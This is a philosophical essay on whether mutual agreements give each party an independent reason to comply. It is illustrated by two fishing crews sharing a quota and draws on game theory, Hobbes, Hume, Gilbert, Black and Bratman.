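# Whether a mutual commitment gives each party its own reason to comply

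## The question and the concepts it needs

In a mutual commitment, each of two or more parties undertakes to the others to do its part. Treaties, commercial contracts, ceasefires and joint pledges by rival companies all take this form. Such a commitment may give each party a reason to do its part, but philosophers, lawyers and game theorists disagree about whether that reason holds whatever the others do or only while the others do their part.

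Suppose two fishing crews work the same bay, one from the north shore and one from the south, and the fish are running out. Before the season opens, they sign an agreement in which each promises the other to land no more than ten tonnes a week. A crew complies if it keeps to the quota and defaults if it goes over. The boats fish out of sight of each other. Early in the season, the north crew has its ten tonnes for that week in the hold and could catch more. Does the agreement give it a reason to stop fishing, and does that reason depend on what the south crew is doing?

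### Three claims and four cases

The reply that the north crew has an independent reason to comply could mean only that signing gave it a new reason. The crew already had grounds to spare the fish, since a thinner stock means poorer catches next year, but those grounds do not depend on the agreement. The reply could also mean that the new reason holds while the south crew's conduct is unknown, so that "they may be cheating" is no excuse. The strongest version is that the reason still holds even if the south crew does default.

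One of these claims can be true while another is false. A promise might create a new reason that lapses at the first doubt about the other party, or one that withstands doubt but lapses on proof of default. A reason might also withstand both without coming from the agreement. If a statute already capped every catch at ten tonnes, the north crew would have to obey it whatever the south crew did, and whether or not the crews had signed anything. An independent reason is a reason to comply that does not lapse because another party defaults or may default. For a mutual commitment to supply one, the reason must also be new.

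Four situations bring out the differences, and an account of how signing creates reasons needs an answer for each.

1. The south crew complies. It unloads in public every evening and has never gone over.
2. The south crew's conduct is unknown to anyone on the north boat.
3. The south crew will clearly default. It has taken on extra hands and sold twenty tonnes in advance to a cannery, but it has not yet passed the quota.
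4. The south crew has already defaulted, and the twenty tonnes are on the quay.

The difference between a default that is certain and one that has happened matters. While the extra fish are still in the sea, the south crew can change its mind, the north crew can plead or threaten, and nobody has yet broken a promise. Once the fish are on the quay, the north crew can no longer prevent that breach and can only decide how to respond.

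### Conditions, reasons and debts

A commitment can be conditional on signing, so that it binds a party only if the others also commit themselves. If the south crew had refused to sign, the north crew's signature would presumably not have bound it to anything. A commitment can also be conditional on compliance, so that it binds a party only if the others also do what they committed to. Once both crews have signed, the condition about signing is permanently met, but the condition about compliance can fail on any day of the season. A skipper can say without contradiction that he would never have signed alone and that, having signed together with the others, he will keep his word even if they break theirs. So parties' insistence on signing together does not by itself show that their reasons depend on one another's conduct afterwards.

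Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) starts from this distinction. Here, "reason" means the normative kind and "motive" the other. The north skipper may turn for home because he dreads the gossip in the harbour, without thinking of the promise. The promise can still be a reason for him to turn, though it was not his motive. A skipper who feels bound by a forged signature has a motive, but the signature gives him no reason to comply. Evidence that people keep their agreements is primarily evidence about their motives.

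A reason can also count without being decisive. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, treats a promise as an obligation that someone creates by communicating the intention of hereby undertaking it. Such obligations can conflict. If the north skipper has promised his creditors a full hold and the south crew a small one in the same week, both promises count, but he can keep only one. The same point applies to cases of default. Suppose everyone agrees that the north crew may fish on once the south crew has landed its twenty tonnes. The north crew's reason to comply may have lapsed, or it may remain but be outweighed by the prospect of bankruptcy. If it is only outweighed, the crew may still have to explain itself or pay something. It is therefore worth distinguishing the performance obligation, which is the obligation to do the very thing undertaken (land no more than ten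 tonnes), from any duty to compensate or explain.

Promises also differ from most moral requirements in whom they are owed to. The duty not to injure people is owed to everyone, but on the common view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes it, a promisor owes performance only to the people who received the promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the promisee as having a temporary authority over that part of the promisor's conduct. The promisee can give up this authority, so if the south crew tells the north crew to take what it likes, the north crew is no longer bound. (This power works differently in Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, in which the parties make one commitment together and none can cancel it alone.) In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Hobbes distinguished the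 person whom a breach wrongs from the person whom it hurts. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, and the servant, who has covenanted to obey, keeps it, the stranger goes without the money but it is the master who is wronged. Similarly, a third village on the bay may lose its living if the north crew overfishes, yet have no complaint under an agreement it never signed.

How much the other side's failure to comply matters may depend on why breaking a promise is wrong. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts philosophers who derive the obligation from a duty to follow the rules of a social practice with those who think a breach directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. If the north crew's duty is to the practice, the south crew's cheating does not obviously cancel it, unless the rules make an exception for that case. But if a breach would wrong the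 south crew itself, we can fairly ask what complaint that crew could still make with twenty tonnes on the quay.

### Two games

Game theory describes what each party gains, leaving obligation aside. When two parties can each comply or default, each has four possible payoffs: T (temptation, for defaulting against a complier), R (reward, when both comply), P (punishment, when both default) and S (sucker, for complying against a defaulter). Two orderings of these payoffs dominate the discussion of cooperation. The table gives the north crew's payoffs under each, with numbers that *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) uses to compare them. The south crew's payoffs mirror them.

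| Game | North crew's choice | South crew complies | South crew defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Comply | R = 3 | S = 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Default | T = 4 | P = 2 |
| Stag hunt | Comply | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Stag hunt | Default | T = 3 | P = 3 |

A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. The bay is one if each crew keeps the extra fish it catches while both bear the damage to the stock. Against a complier, the north crew gets 4 by defaulting and 3 by complying. Against a defaulter, it gets 2 by defaulting and 1 by complying. Defaulting strictly dominates complying, which means that it gives a party a higher payoff whatever the other party does. The same holds for the south crew, so both default and get 2 where they could have had 3. Mutual default is the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The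 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, for this argument, each player needs to know only its own payoffs and needs no opinion about the other's character.

In a stag hunt, R is the highest payoff and S the lowest, with T and P between them. The name comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a deer only together, though each can catch a hare alone. The bay has this structure if the fish recover only when both crews hold back, so that restraint by one crew is wasted. There are now two equilibria, mutual compliance and mutual default, and the north crew's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to the south crew complying. Complying is worth 4p on average and defaulting is worth 3 regardless, so the north crew should comply only if p is above three quarters. For any stag hunt, the threshold is (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).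 In the prisoner's dilemma, defaulting is better for every value of p.

So neither game gives a party an independent reason to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party has a reason to default whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, there is a good reason to comply if the south crew complies, but not if it is certain to default. When the other crew's conduct is unknown, whether there is such a reason depends on p. Compliance would dominate only if R exceeded T and S exceeded P. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes a game of this kind, which he calls Prisoner's Delight. Two men sit one behind the other in a rowing boat, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each would rather row than not, whether or not the other does. If the men sit side by side with one oar each, so that a single rower only turns the boat in circles, they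 are in a stag hunt. If they each have a pair of oars again but no dinner is waiting, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The men with a dinner waiting have independent reasons, but they had them before anyone promised anything. Signing can make a difference only in the other two boats. In the stag hunt, it might do so by raising each party's confidence in the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence doesn't help, so signing would have to either change the payoffs by attaching a breach cost (whatever a party loses by defaulting that it wouldn't have lost without signing) or supply a kind of reason that the payoffs leave out.

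### Hobbes and Hume on who goes first

Hobbes discussed this problem long before the games existed. The fourteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, contains both kinds of condition. His second law of nature tells each man to give up his right to everything if the others are willing to do the same, or "when others are so too". If they are not, he has no reason to, because he would only make himself prey. This law is close to a condition on signing. Hobbes then turns to people who have made a covenant and must trust each other to perform it later. If no power over them both can compel performance, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void, because the party who performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Under a government that punishes breach, that fear is no longer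 reasonable, and the first party has to perform.

Hobbes adds that the suspicion must rest on something that arose after the covenant, because what did not stop a man from promising should not excuse him from performing. If the north crew knew when it signed that the south crew were notorious cheats, it cannot plead their reputation now, though it may be able to plead the contract with the cannery if that came later. Hobbes uses a similar argument in chapter 15 against those who thought they need not keep faith with heretics, or with people who break their covenants with others. He says that any fault sufficient to discharge a covenant ought to have kept people from making it.

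The same chapter contains Hobbes's reply to "the Foole", who holds that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it pays. Hobbes answers that a gamble that could be expected to ruin a man does not become wise because luck saves him. In a state of war nobody survives without confederates, and someone who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join or remain in a confederacy only through its members' mistakes, which he has no right to count on. Hobbes applies this reply only where one party has already performed or there is a power to compel performance. He now writes that mutual promises with no security on either side are not covenants at all. This is harsher than chapter 14, where such a covenant seems to exist until suspicion undoes it. On the harsher wording, two crews who sign an agreement in a bay without an inspector gain no reason to comply. On the milder one,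 they gain a reason that lasts only until new evidence suggests a coming default. A crew whose partner has already complied has a reason to comply on either wording. Hobbes does not settle whether a party under a working government is still bound when its partner defaults anyway. He names two ways out of a covenant, performing it and being forgiven, and does not include the other side's default.

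David Hume illustrated the difficulty with two farmers in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if each helped the other. But neither feels any kindness towards the other, and the farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in. He therefore does not help, and both lose their harvests because they do not trust each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a sequential prisoner's dilemma and solves it by starting from the last move. The farmer who moves second will not help whatever the first mover has done, because he prefers T to R if the first has helped and P to S if he has not. The first mover is therefore choosing between S and P, and he chooses P. In a stag hunt, moving in turn does solve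 the problem, because the second party will want to comply if the first has.

Hume's remedy is the promise. He thinks that announcing a resolution to help would not bind anyone, because it only reports motives the speaker already has. A promise adds something because people have agreed on a form of words whose user accepts the penalty of "never being trusted again" if he fails. Interest is thus the first obligation to keep promises, and a moral sentiment joins it later. Hume clearly accepts the claim that signing adds something new. He is less definite on the other claims. He states the penalty without any exception for a party whose partner defaulted first, but he also says that each person performs because he is assured that the others will. And the rest of the harbour probably would not stop trusting a north crew that overfished only after the south crew had.

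Skyrms calculated the effect of these appeals to the future. Suppose the parties play the prisoner's dilemma in the table, with a 60 per cent chance after each round that they will play another. Each party either always defaults or follows a policy called Trigger, which is to comply until the other party defaults and to default ever after. Two Trigger players can expect 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 each, and two constant defaulters 5 each. When a constant defaulter meets a Trigger player, the defaulter can expect 7 and the Trigger player 4. Trigger is therefore the better policy against a Trigger player, though it would not be if the chance of another round fell below one half. The result is a stag hunt, and Skyrms concludes that Hobbes's reply works on a fool only if the fool believes that the people around him are not fools. On these numbers, the north crew needs to be more than two-thirds sure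 that the south crew is playing Trigger before Trigger is its own best policy. Even then, it has reason to follow only a conditional policy, which is to comply until the other side defaults.

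## Whether an agreement is two promises or one joint commitment

A crew can adopt or drop a policy like Trigger without telling anybody. An agreement is supposed to tie the crews to each other, and the obvious way to make one is to exchange promises. Each crew promises the other that it will keep to the quota, and the two promises together are the agreement. This is the standard view among philosophers, and some accounts of contract in the common law come close to it. But it is hard to say what each crew has promised to do if the other breaks its word.

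### Three ways to pair the promises

In *Two Theories of Agreement* (2007), the legal philosopher Oliver Black raises three objections to the view, one for each obvious way of wording the promises. Suppose each crew promises unconditionally to keep to the quota. When the south crew lands its twenty tonnes, it breaks its promise. But the north crew's promise was about its own catch, so it still has to keep to ten tonnes a week while its neighbour empties the bay. A crew could choose to bind itself like this, but people who sign a quota together don't usually think they have done so. Black holds that two unconditional promises are not enough to make an agreement.

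The natural fix is for each crew to promise to keep to ten tonnes if the other does. If only one crew goes over, it has broken its promise. But if both go over, neither has, because each promised only to match the other's restraint. The crews could overfish every week until the bay was empty without either breaking its word. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, keeping these promises rules out the two outcomes in which one crew exploits the other, but not mutual default, which the crews signed to escape. Their position is now more like a stag hunt, and the promises give neither crew grounds to expect the other to comply.

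That leaves a mixed pair, in which the north crew promises unconditionally and the south crew promises to comply if the north crew does. Both crews can now keep their promises only by keeping to the quota, because the north crew has to comply and its compliance triggers the south crew's promise. But their obligations are unequal, since the south crew may overfish if the north crew does, while the north crew must stop at ten tonnes even if the south crew overfishes. Black objects that this violates a condition of interdependence, roughly that neither party's obligation should outlast the other's.

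| How the crews promise | Who breaks a promise if both overfish? | Does the south crew's default free the north crew? | Does the north crew's default free the south crew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both without condition | Both crews | No | No |
| Each on condition that the other complies | Neither crew | Yes | Yes |
| North without condition, south on condition that north complies | The north crew | No | Yes |

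A more ingenious skipper might build the other side's condition into his own. He promises to keep to ten tonnes on the condition that the south crew will do so if he does. Let P stand for "the north crew complies" (not the payoff also called P) and Q for "the south crew complies". The skipper has promised to make it true that (P implies Q) implies P. Logicians usually treat a conditional as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which makes this formula equivalent to plain P. If the north crew complies, P is true, so the formula is true. If the north crew overfishes, P is false, so "P implies Q" is true and the formula as a whole is false. The skipper therefore keeps his promise exactly when he keeps to the quota, which means he has promised unconditionally. Adding another layer gives ((Q implies P) implies Q) implies P, which reduces to "Q implies P", the simple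 conditional promise. Further layers alternate between these two results.

Wording the promises differently would not solve the problem. If each crew is to be freed when the other overfishes, each must be able to overfish alongside the other without breaking its promise. But then both can overfish and neither has broken its promise, which was the problem with the two conditional promises. This argument covers every promise whose fulfilment depends only on which crews comply. It doesn't cover promises in which the order of events matters, or devices such as computer programs that read each other and so respond to the other side's commitment as well as its conduct.

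We might also distinguish an obligation to act if something happens from an obligation that arises only if it happens. If the north crew has an obligation to comply-if-the-south-crew-complies, it has that obligation from the day it signs. It could discharge it by finding the south crew a buyer for twenty tonnes, since the south crew would then not comply. If instead an obligation to comply arises only once the south crew complies, the north crew owes nothing until then, and afterwards owes ten tonnes unconditionally. Gilbert (1993) draws a similar contrast between conditions internal and external to a promise in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*.

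Moving the condition outside the promise does not help if the condition is still the other crew's compliance, because each obligation then waits for the other crew to act and neither may ever arise. A commitment conditional on signing, where the condition is the other crew's promise, helps more. The north skipper says that if the south crew promises to keep to the quota, he promises the same, and the south skipper then promises. Both obligations can begin at that moment, giving both crews a reason to comply. But as Gilbert points out, the obligations are independent once they exist, so the south crew's default still leaves the north crew bound alone.

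### One commitment made by two parties

Gilbert concludes that promises are the wrong starting point for understanding agreements. In her example, Mike suggests that he walk the dog, Fido, at three and that Jane feed him at five, and Jane says that's fine. If they had exchanged promises, Mike would have owed Jane the walk as soon as he spoke, before she owed him anything. And if he then failed to walk Fido, she would still be bound by her promise to feed him. Gilbert thinks both results are wrong. She argues that in an everyday agreement the obligations begin at the same time and neither can exist without the other, so if either party breaks the agreement, "neither obligation remains".

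The main support for the second criterion is that it sounds right, and the example is not ideal for testing it. Jane ought to feed the dog whatever Mike did at three, because the dog is hungry. We can agree with Gilbert only if we set that reason aside and ask whether she still owes it to Mike. Similarly, the thinning stock in the bay gives the north crew a reason for restraint that has nothing to do with the south crew. Once we set that aside too, it is plausible that the south crew can no longer demand that the north crew, which it has cheated, keep to ten tonnes. It is less clear that the obligation has vanished, since the south crew might have lost only its right to complain.

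Gilbert's positive theory begins with a decision by one person. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When she notices, she reproaches herself. She has made a mistake even if she chose the cafe on a whim and it has nothing to recommend it. Her decision gives her a reason to go there, but she can get rid of that reason by changing her mind. In Gilbert's view, we would not call this reason an obligation, because we do not speak of an obligation when the person who has it can create or destroy it simply by willing to.

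An agreement is a decision that people make jointly. To form one, each party openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others to a certain plan, and it must be common knowledge among them that they have all done so. Nobody is committed until the last party has expressed readiness. Gilbert compares the resulting joint commitment to a string that two people hold taut between them, which neither can do alone. Each party has an individual commitment to do its part, but these commitments come from the joint one and exist only while it does. The parties need not feel any other common purpose. They may have met five minutes earlier, or only by email, and each may privately hope the plan fails.

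It follows that neither party can cancel a joint commitment alone. A person can cancel a personal decision by changing his mind, but ending a joint commitment requires the agreement of all the parties, unless they have arranged otherwise in advance, for instance by giving one of them the power to end it. Without such an arrangement, a north skipper who has changed his mind about the quota still has his reason to comply. Gilbert calls this reason an obligation because it does not depend on his will alone.

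The theory also explains whom he owes it to. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, a later lecture, Gilbert imagines that José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops. Marta can demand that he carry on and can rebuke him if he doesn't, but a passer-by could not obviously do either. Gilbert argues that Marta has this standing because she helped make the commitment, and so helped determine what the two of them ought to do. On this account, the south crew in the bay has a standing that the third village lacks, because the third village took no part in deciding how much the north crew would catch.

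None of this requires anyone to rely on the agreement or gain from it. Gilbert imagines two friends who agree, on a whim, that one of them will walk out and say "Bip" and the other will say "Bop". Neither cares whether it happens or will plan around it, yet the agreement seems to bind them both. Her theory accounts for this easily, which counts in its favour over theories that base the obligation on reliance or a social practice.

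The north crew's reason to comply may not be a strong one. Gilbert grants that the claim that a decision gives a person any reason at all may seem to need an argument. She thinks acting on a decision is good because it is consistent, and she says that consistency is only one aspect of goodness. Sophia can restore consistency by turning round or by choosing another cafe. The north crew cannot revise the joint decision by itself, so it can be consistent only by complying. That makes the demand for consistency harder to escape, but no weightier. A skipper with creditors may not care much whether his conduct matches a decision he once helped to make.

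Whatever its weight, this reason has definite implications in all four cases. If the south crew complies, the north crew has an obligation to comply. If nobody knows what the south crew is doing, the north crew still has that obligation, because doubt neither cancels nor breaks a joint commitment. The obligation also survives the contract with the cannery, because the south crew doesn't break the agreement until it exceeds ten tonnes, and Gilbert writes that the constraints "exist in full force right up to the break". Hobbes, by contrast, held that new grounds for suspicion could void a covenant if no power compelled performance. Once the twenty tonnes are on the quay, the agreement no longer requires anything of the north crew.

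### Whether default ends the commitment or lets the others end it

On the last of these cases, Gilbert writes in the 1993 article that if one party breaks the commitment, it is broken for everyone and no longer requires any action of anyone. That makes the release automatic. Other passages in the same article fit this less well. She writes that the obligations of an agreement stand until the parties agree to dissolve it, and do not go away unless the parties rescind it. Taken by themselves, those passages imply that the south crew's default would not dissolve the agreement. At most, it would allow the north crew to call the agreement off.

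The difference matters because an innocent party may want the agreement to continue. Suppose the south crew exceeds the quota once, in the third week of a twenty-week season. The north crew would rather have seventeen more weeks of restraint than unrestricted fishing. If default ends the commitment automatically, the north crew can no longer demand that restraint, and the south crew has gained by cheating a release it could not get by changing its mind. Gilbert can reply that breaking a commitment does not cancel it, since the party that breaks it wrongs the others and they may rebuke it. But a crew that had sold its fish in advance might willingly accept a rebuke in return for seventeen weeks without a quota. Letting the north crew choose whether to end the commitment would be more attractive. But the north crew's obligation would then continue until it chose to end the commitment, and the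 two obligations would no longer depend on each other quite as her second criterion requires.

It is also unclear when a violation breaks the whole agreement. Mike and Jane each have one thing to do on one afternoon, but the fishing quota applies every week. A crew that lands ten and a half tonnes in one week has certainly violated the quota. We can't determine whether that violation destroys the whole agreement or only the part that concerns that week just from the idea that a joint commitment binds the parties as one. Lawyers have rules for separating serious breaches from minor ones, but those rules don't follow from the structure of joint commitment.

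These difficulties grow with the number of parties. Gilbert's main examples have two, but her definition covers any number. Suppose ten villages sign the quota and one defaults. If that breaks the agreement for all of them, the other nine are free at once, including those that had never heard of the village that cheated. The agreement would then be fragile even if each village were reliable. If each has a 95 per cent chance of getting through the season without a default, and the chances are independent, the probability that all ten do so is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

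Suppose instead that the default only lets the others end the commitment. Under Gilbert's ordinary rule for cancellation, all ten would have to agree to end it, so the defaulter could veto the release of its victims. If the defaulter loses that veto by defaulting, the other nine must still agree among themselves, and any one of them can hold the other eight to the quota by refusing. Gilbert also holds that a joint commitment cannot be rescinded for one party without being rescinded for the others. If the nine expelled the defaulter and carried on, they would therefore seem to need a new commitment, which they would have to form by expressing their readiness again.

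Gilbert allows the parties to settle such matters in advance. She notes that special understandings can let one person rescind a commitment when this would otherwise require everyone's consent, and that the parties can give one member the power to make new commitments for all of them. The ten villages could therefore appoint a committee to decide whether a default should end the quota, suspend it or lead to the offender's expulsion. Their reasons after a default would then depend largely on the procedure they had accepted, and much less on the mere fact of their joint commitment.

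### Coerced and immoral agreements

If obligation comes simply from having made a joint commitment, it should not matter much how the parties came to make it or what they agreed to do. Gilbert accepts this consequence. Philosophers commonly hold that an agreement made under threat binds nobody, and many add that it isn't an agreement at all. They reason that every genuine agreement creates a moral obligation to keep it and that a coerced one creates none. Gilbert objects that people who make everyday agreements know they are making them. On the rival view, a person under pressure could not know whether he had agreed to anything until he had judged whether the pressure amounted to coercion, which can be a delicate moral question.

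Gilbert also rejects the argument that coerced agreements are impossible because agreements must be voluntary. If a trickster covers up a contract and Betty signs it thinking she is giving him her autograph, she has not agreed to its terms. But if a gunman tells her to sign, she may read the terms, see that she has no better option and decide to sign. Gilbert thinks this decision is enough for an agreement, even though it is unfree.

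In another of Gilbert's examples, Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. Ben now has an obligation to marry her, even though the father may have no moral right to the marriage and no grounds for complaint if Ben runs away, and Ben may have excellent reasons to run. In a further case, an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he ransacks the house, and she may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room. Gilbert thinks Emily would have made a real agreement but would be right to break it.

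Gilbert distinguishes two kinds of obligation. Sally, out for a walk, sees a child fall and break an arm, and ought to help at once. A minute later an elderly man nearby has a heart attack. Sally should now go to him, and she violates no obligation by doing so, because she is no longer obligated to help the child immediately. By contrast, if I agree to come to your party and miss it to save a life, I do the right thing but still break the agreement. The obligation of an agreement lasts as long as the agreement does, even if other considerations outweigh it. Gilbert therefore calls it an equivocation to argue that a coerced agreement creates no obligation of the second kind because it creates none of the first.

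She treats immoral agreements in the same way. Suppose the two crews agree to cut the third village's nets one night, and the south crew stays in bed. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert maintains that partners in a wrongful project owe it to each other to do their parts and have the standing to demand this. But they ought not to make such demands or give in to them. A review of her 2006 book, *A Theory of Political Obligation*, says that perhaps her most startling claim is that coerced and immoral commitments create genuine obligations.

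Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, explain Gilbert's reasoning. She takes it as an intuition that every promise creates an obligation to keep it. The obligation is pro tanto, so stronger considerations can outweigh it. Moral principles could hardly generate an obligation to do something heinous. So if every promise binds, including a promise to cut nets, the obligation cannot be a moral requirement.

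This position is consistent, but it implies that the north crew's reason to respect the quota, which comes from the joint commitment, is of the same kind as its reason to cut the nets. Something other than joint commitment must therefore make the first agreement worth keeping and the second worth breaking. Some philosophers grant that a person can be coerced into promising but deny that such a promise adds any moral reason to keep it. They can accept Gilbert's account of when people have agreed while doubting that an agreement always counts in favour of the act.

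The theory also treats coercion and cheating in oddly different ways. On the 1993 account, a crew that signed because its neighbour threatened to burn its boat still has an obligation to comply, while a crew that signed freely loses its obligation when its neighbour cheats. Gilbert would say that the threat explains how the commitment arose, whereas the cheating determines whether it still exists. Even so, many people would expect a party's wrongdoing before the signature to matter at least as much as its wrongdoing afterwards. Hobbes treated the two alike, arguing that a fault sufficient to discharge a covenant should have been sufficient to prevent it.

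### Better promises, or an offer and an acceptance

Kent Bach defended the orthodox view in *Terms of Agreement* (1995). He replied that Gilbert's examples are exchanges of promises only in a weak sense, and that we should judge the view by exchanges in a fuller sense. A trade in goods suggests the difference. If one fisherman leaves a net on his neighbour's doorstep and the neighbour later leaves him a rope, they have given each other presents. In a trade, each gives up his own thing for the other's. If the crews trade their promises in this way, neither promise need take effect before the other, and Gilbert's complaint about the first speaker loses its force.

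Her complaint about what happens after a default is harder to answer with this comparison. A fisherman who trades his net for a rope does not get the net back when the rope frays a year later. Likewise, the north crew has received the promise it bargained for, and the south crew's later failure to keep that promise does not by itself release the north crew from its own. For a default to release the north crew, the exchange has to include a term about default.

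Such a term is easy to write. Each crew could promise to keep to ten tonnes from today until the other goes over. Both would have an obligation from the start. The first crew to go over would break its promise, since the other had not yet done so, and the other would then be free. If both went over at the same moment, both would be in breach. Neither crew would be left bound alone, and they could not both overfish without a breach. The earlier argument does not apply to this term because the order of events now matters. The term would be hard to apply in a bay where the boats fish out of sight of each other and each crew can claim to have gone over second, but Gilbert's theory has the same problem, since there too a crew must know whether the other has broken the agreement.

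Gilbert denies that any exchange of promises, even conditional ones, can satisfy both of her criteria. She could say that the crews' obligations under this clause are not truly interdependent, since the crews could have left the clause out, whereas the obligations of a joint commitment are necessarily interdependent. But a crew deciding whether to keep fishing needs to know only whether its neighbour's default has freed it, and the clause settles that as well as a joint commitment does. Gilbert's better reply is that Mike and Jane mention no such clause, yet it seems to her that Mike's failure releases Jane. A defender of promises would have to say that people usually understand the clause without stating it, which is plausible for some agreements but much less so for others.

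*Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) also treats an agreement as made up of promises, but explains their interdependence by the parties' motives. Each party believes that she will promise if and only if the other does, this belief moves her to promise, and each is aware of this. This fits the skipper who would never have signed alone. But the motive for making a promise does not normally limit how long the promise lasts. If the promises depend on each other only through these motives, the north crew is still bound by its promise after the south crew defaults, and something else would have to release it.

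In her later work, as Salice and Massin explain it, Gilbert analyses a promise as a joint commitment too, in which promisor and promisee endorse a plan that gives the promisor something to do. On this view, two crews that exchange promises have two joint commitments, each with a task for one crew, while two crews that make an agreement have one, with tasks for both. Salice and Massin reject this account of promising. They argue that a promise doesn't always need acceptance, and that Gilbert is mistaken about who makes a promise and what its content is. If the north skipper shouts a promise across the water and the south skipper shrugs, Gilbert has to say that nobody has promised anything yet. Following Adolf Reinach (1913), they hold that promises bind by their nature and that there is no deeper explanation. Their objections threaten her account of agreements much less, because both parties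 take part in making an agreement.

Black considers accepting the breach of interdependence, or looking for a theory of undertakings that avoids his objections, but he prefers to define agreement without undertakings. In *Two Theories of Agreement*, two people have an agreement when one makes an offer and the other accepts it. The south skipper proposes ten tonnes a week each, and the north skipper says "Done". We no longer have to decide which conditional promise each silently made. Gilbert could accept most of this description, since Mike also made a proposal and Jane accepted it. She would add that their words created a joint commitment, and that without one we cannot explain why either of them is bound.

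An offer can contain any terms the parties like. The south skipper could have proposed ten tonnes each with the deal off if either crew went over, or ten tonnes each whatever the other crew did. Had the north skipper accepted either offer, its terms would settle whether he may exceed ten tonnes after the south crew defaults. But skippers who shake hands on "ten tonnes each" often haven't considered either possibility. They have an agreement by Black's definition, but that definition alone doesn't determine what the north crew owes once the south crew has landed twenty tonnes.

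## Shared intention, reliance and assurance as sources of reasons

When the skippers shook hands, each formed a plan for the season, let the other know about it and began to count on the other. Some philosophers hold that ordinary facts like these explain whatever reasons the handshake created, without the need for a single commitment belonging to both crews. They disagree about which of these facts matters, and so about what change on the south shore would make the north crew's reason lapse.

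### Plans that depend on each other

The philosopher Michael Bratman starts with one person's planning. Someone who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, can't also buy a ticket to Paris for the same week, and shouldn't reconsider the trip every morning without new information. Bratman calls these requirements means-end coherence, consistency and stability, and a planner who ignores them is irrational whatever his plan is.

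In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) builds shared intention out of such plans. He gives five conditions that together suffice for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston, though he does not claim that every shared intention meets them.

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car.
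3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each person's intention persists, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

The version in Bratman's *Shared Intention and Mutual Obligation* (1999) had no counterpart to the fourth condition, which matters most here. Bratman mentions three things that could make two intentions depend on each other in this way. The trip may be no fun alone, neither traveller may be able to manage without the other's help, or they may have exchanged promises that oblige each to continue as long as the other does. If the bay is a stag hunt, the crews' need for each other's restraint could make their intentions interdependent, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would probably have to exchange promises.

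J. David Velleman analyses shared intention as a pair of conditional intentions, in which each person intends to act on condition that the other intends likewise. These resemble the two conditional promises that left both crews free to overfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports the worry that such intentions settle nothing, since it would be just as reasonable for both people to refrain. Bratman's intentions have no such condition in their content. The north skipper intends that both crews keep to the quota, and he can do so as long as he can predict that the south skipper will intend it too, much as someone can plan an afternoon on the beach if he can predict sunshine. An earlier draft of *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) adds that only the persistence of the two intentions has to be interdependent, so either can begin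 before the other.

The north crew's plan therefore depends on the south crew's intention rather than its conduct. If the south crew lands eleven tonnes because its scales are faulty, it has defaulted, but it still intends to keep to the quota, so the north crew's intention still has its support. If the south crew stays under ten tonnes only because its engine has failed, it has complied, but the crews no longer share an intention to keep to the quota.

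### Why obligation is common but not built in

Gilbert holds that people who act together always owe it to each other to do their parts. Bratman thinks they usually do, but for ordinary moral reasons. People who share an intention have typically made promises, given assurances or encouraged each other to rely on them, and any of these can create an obligation. Bratman gives examples of shared intention without the obligation. Two acquaintances meet by accident, walk together for a minute and part. Two admirers of the individualist writer Ayn Rand sing a duet after each has told the other that there are "no obligations". In other cases, one person has coerced the other into taking part, or both are engaged in ethnic cleansing. If a participant in ethnic cleansing insisted that his partner could not leave without permission, Bratman would call the demand a bluff.

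Gilbert can reply that the partner does have an obligation, though not a moral one. The duet is harder for her, because the singers explicitly disclaimed the obligation she says they created. Obligation can also exist without shared intention. If both skippers promised insincerely, each may owe the other ten tonnes a week even though neither ever planned to keep to it.

On Bratman's view, a north crew that overfishes while still intending to keep to the quota is therefore irrational, but it has not necessarily wronged anyone. To show that it has wronged the south crew, we need a moral principle as well as a theory of planning. Bratman's view may understate what shared intention involves. Promises made under threat often fail to create obligations, yet we still explain what promising is partly by the obligations it normally creates. Bratman's exceptional cases do not rule out a similar connection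 between shared intention and obligation.

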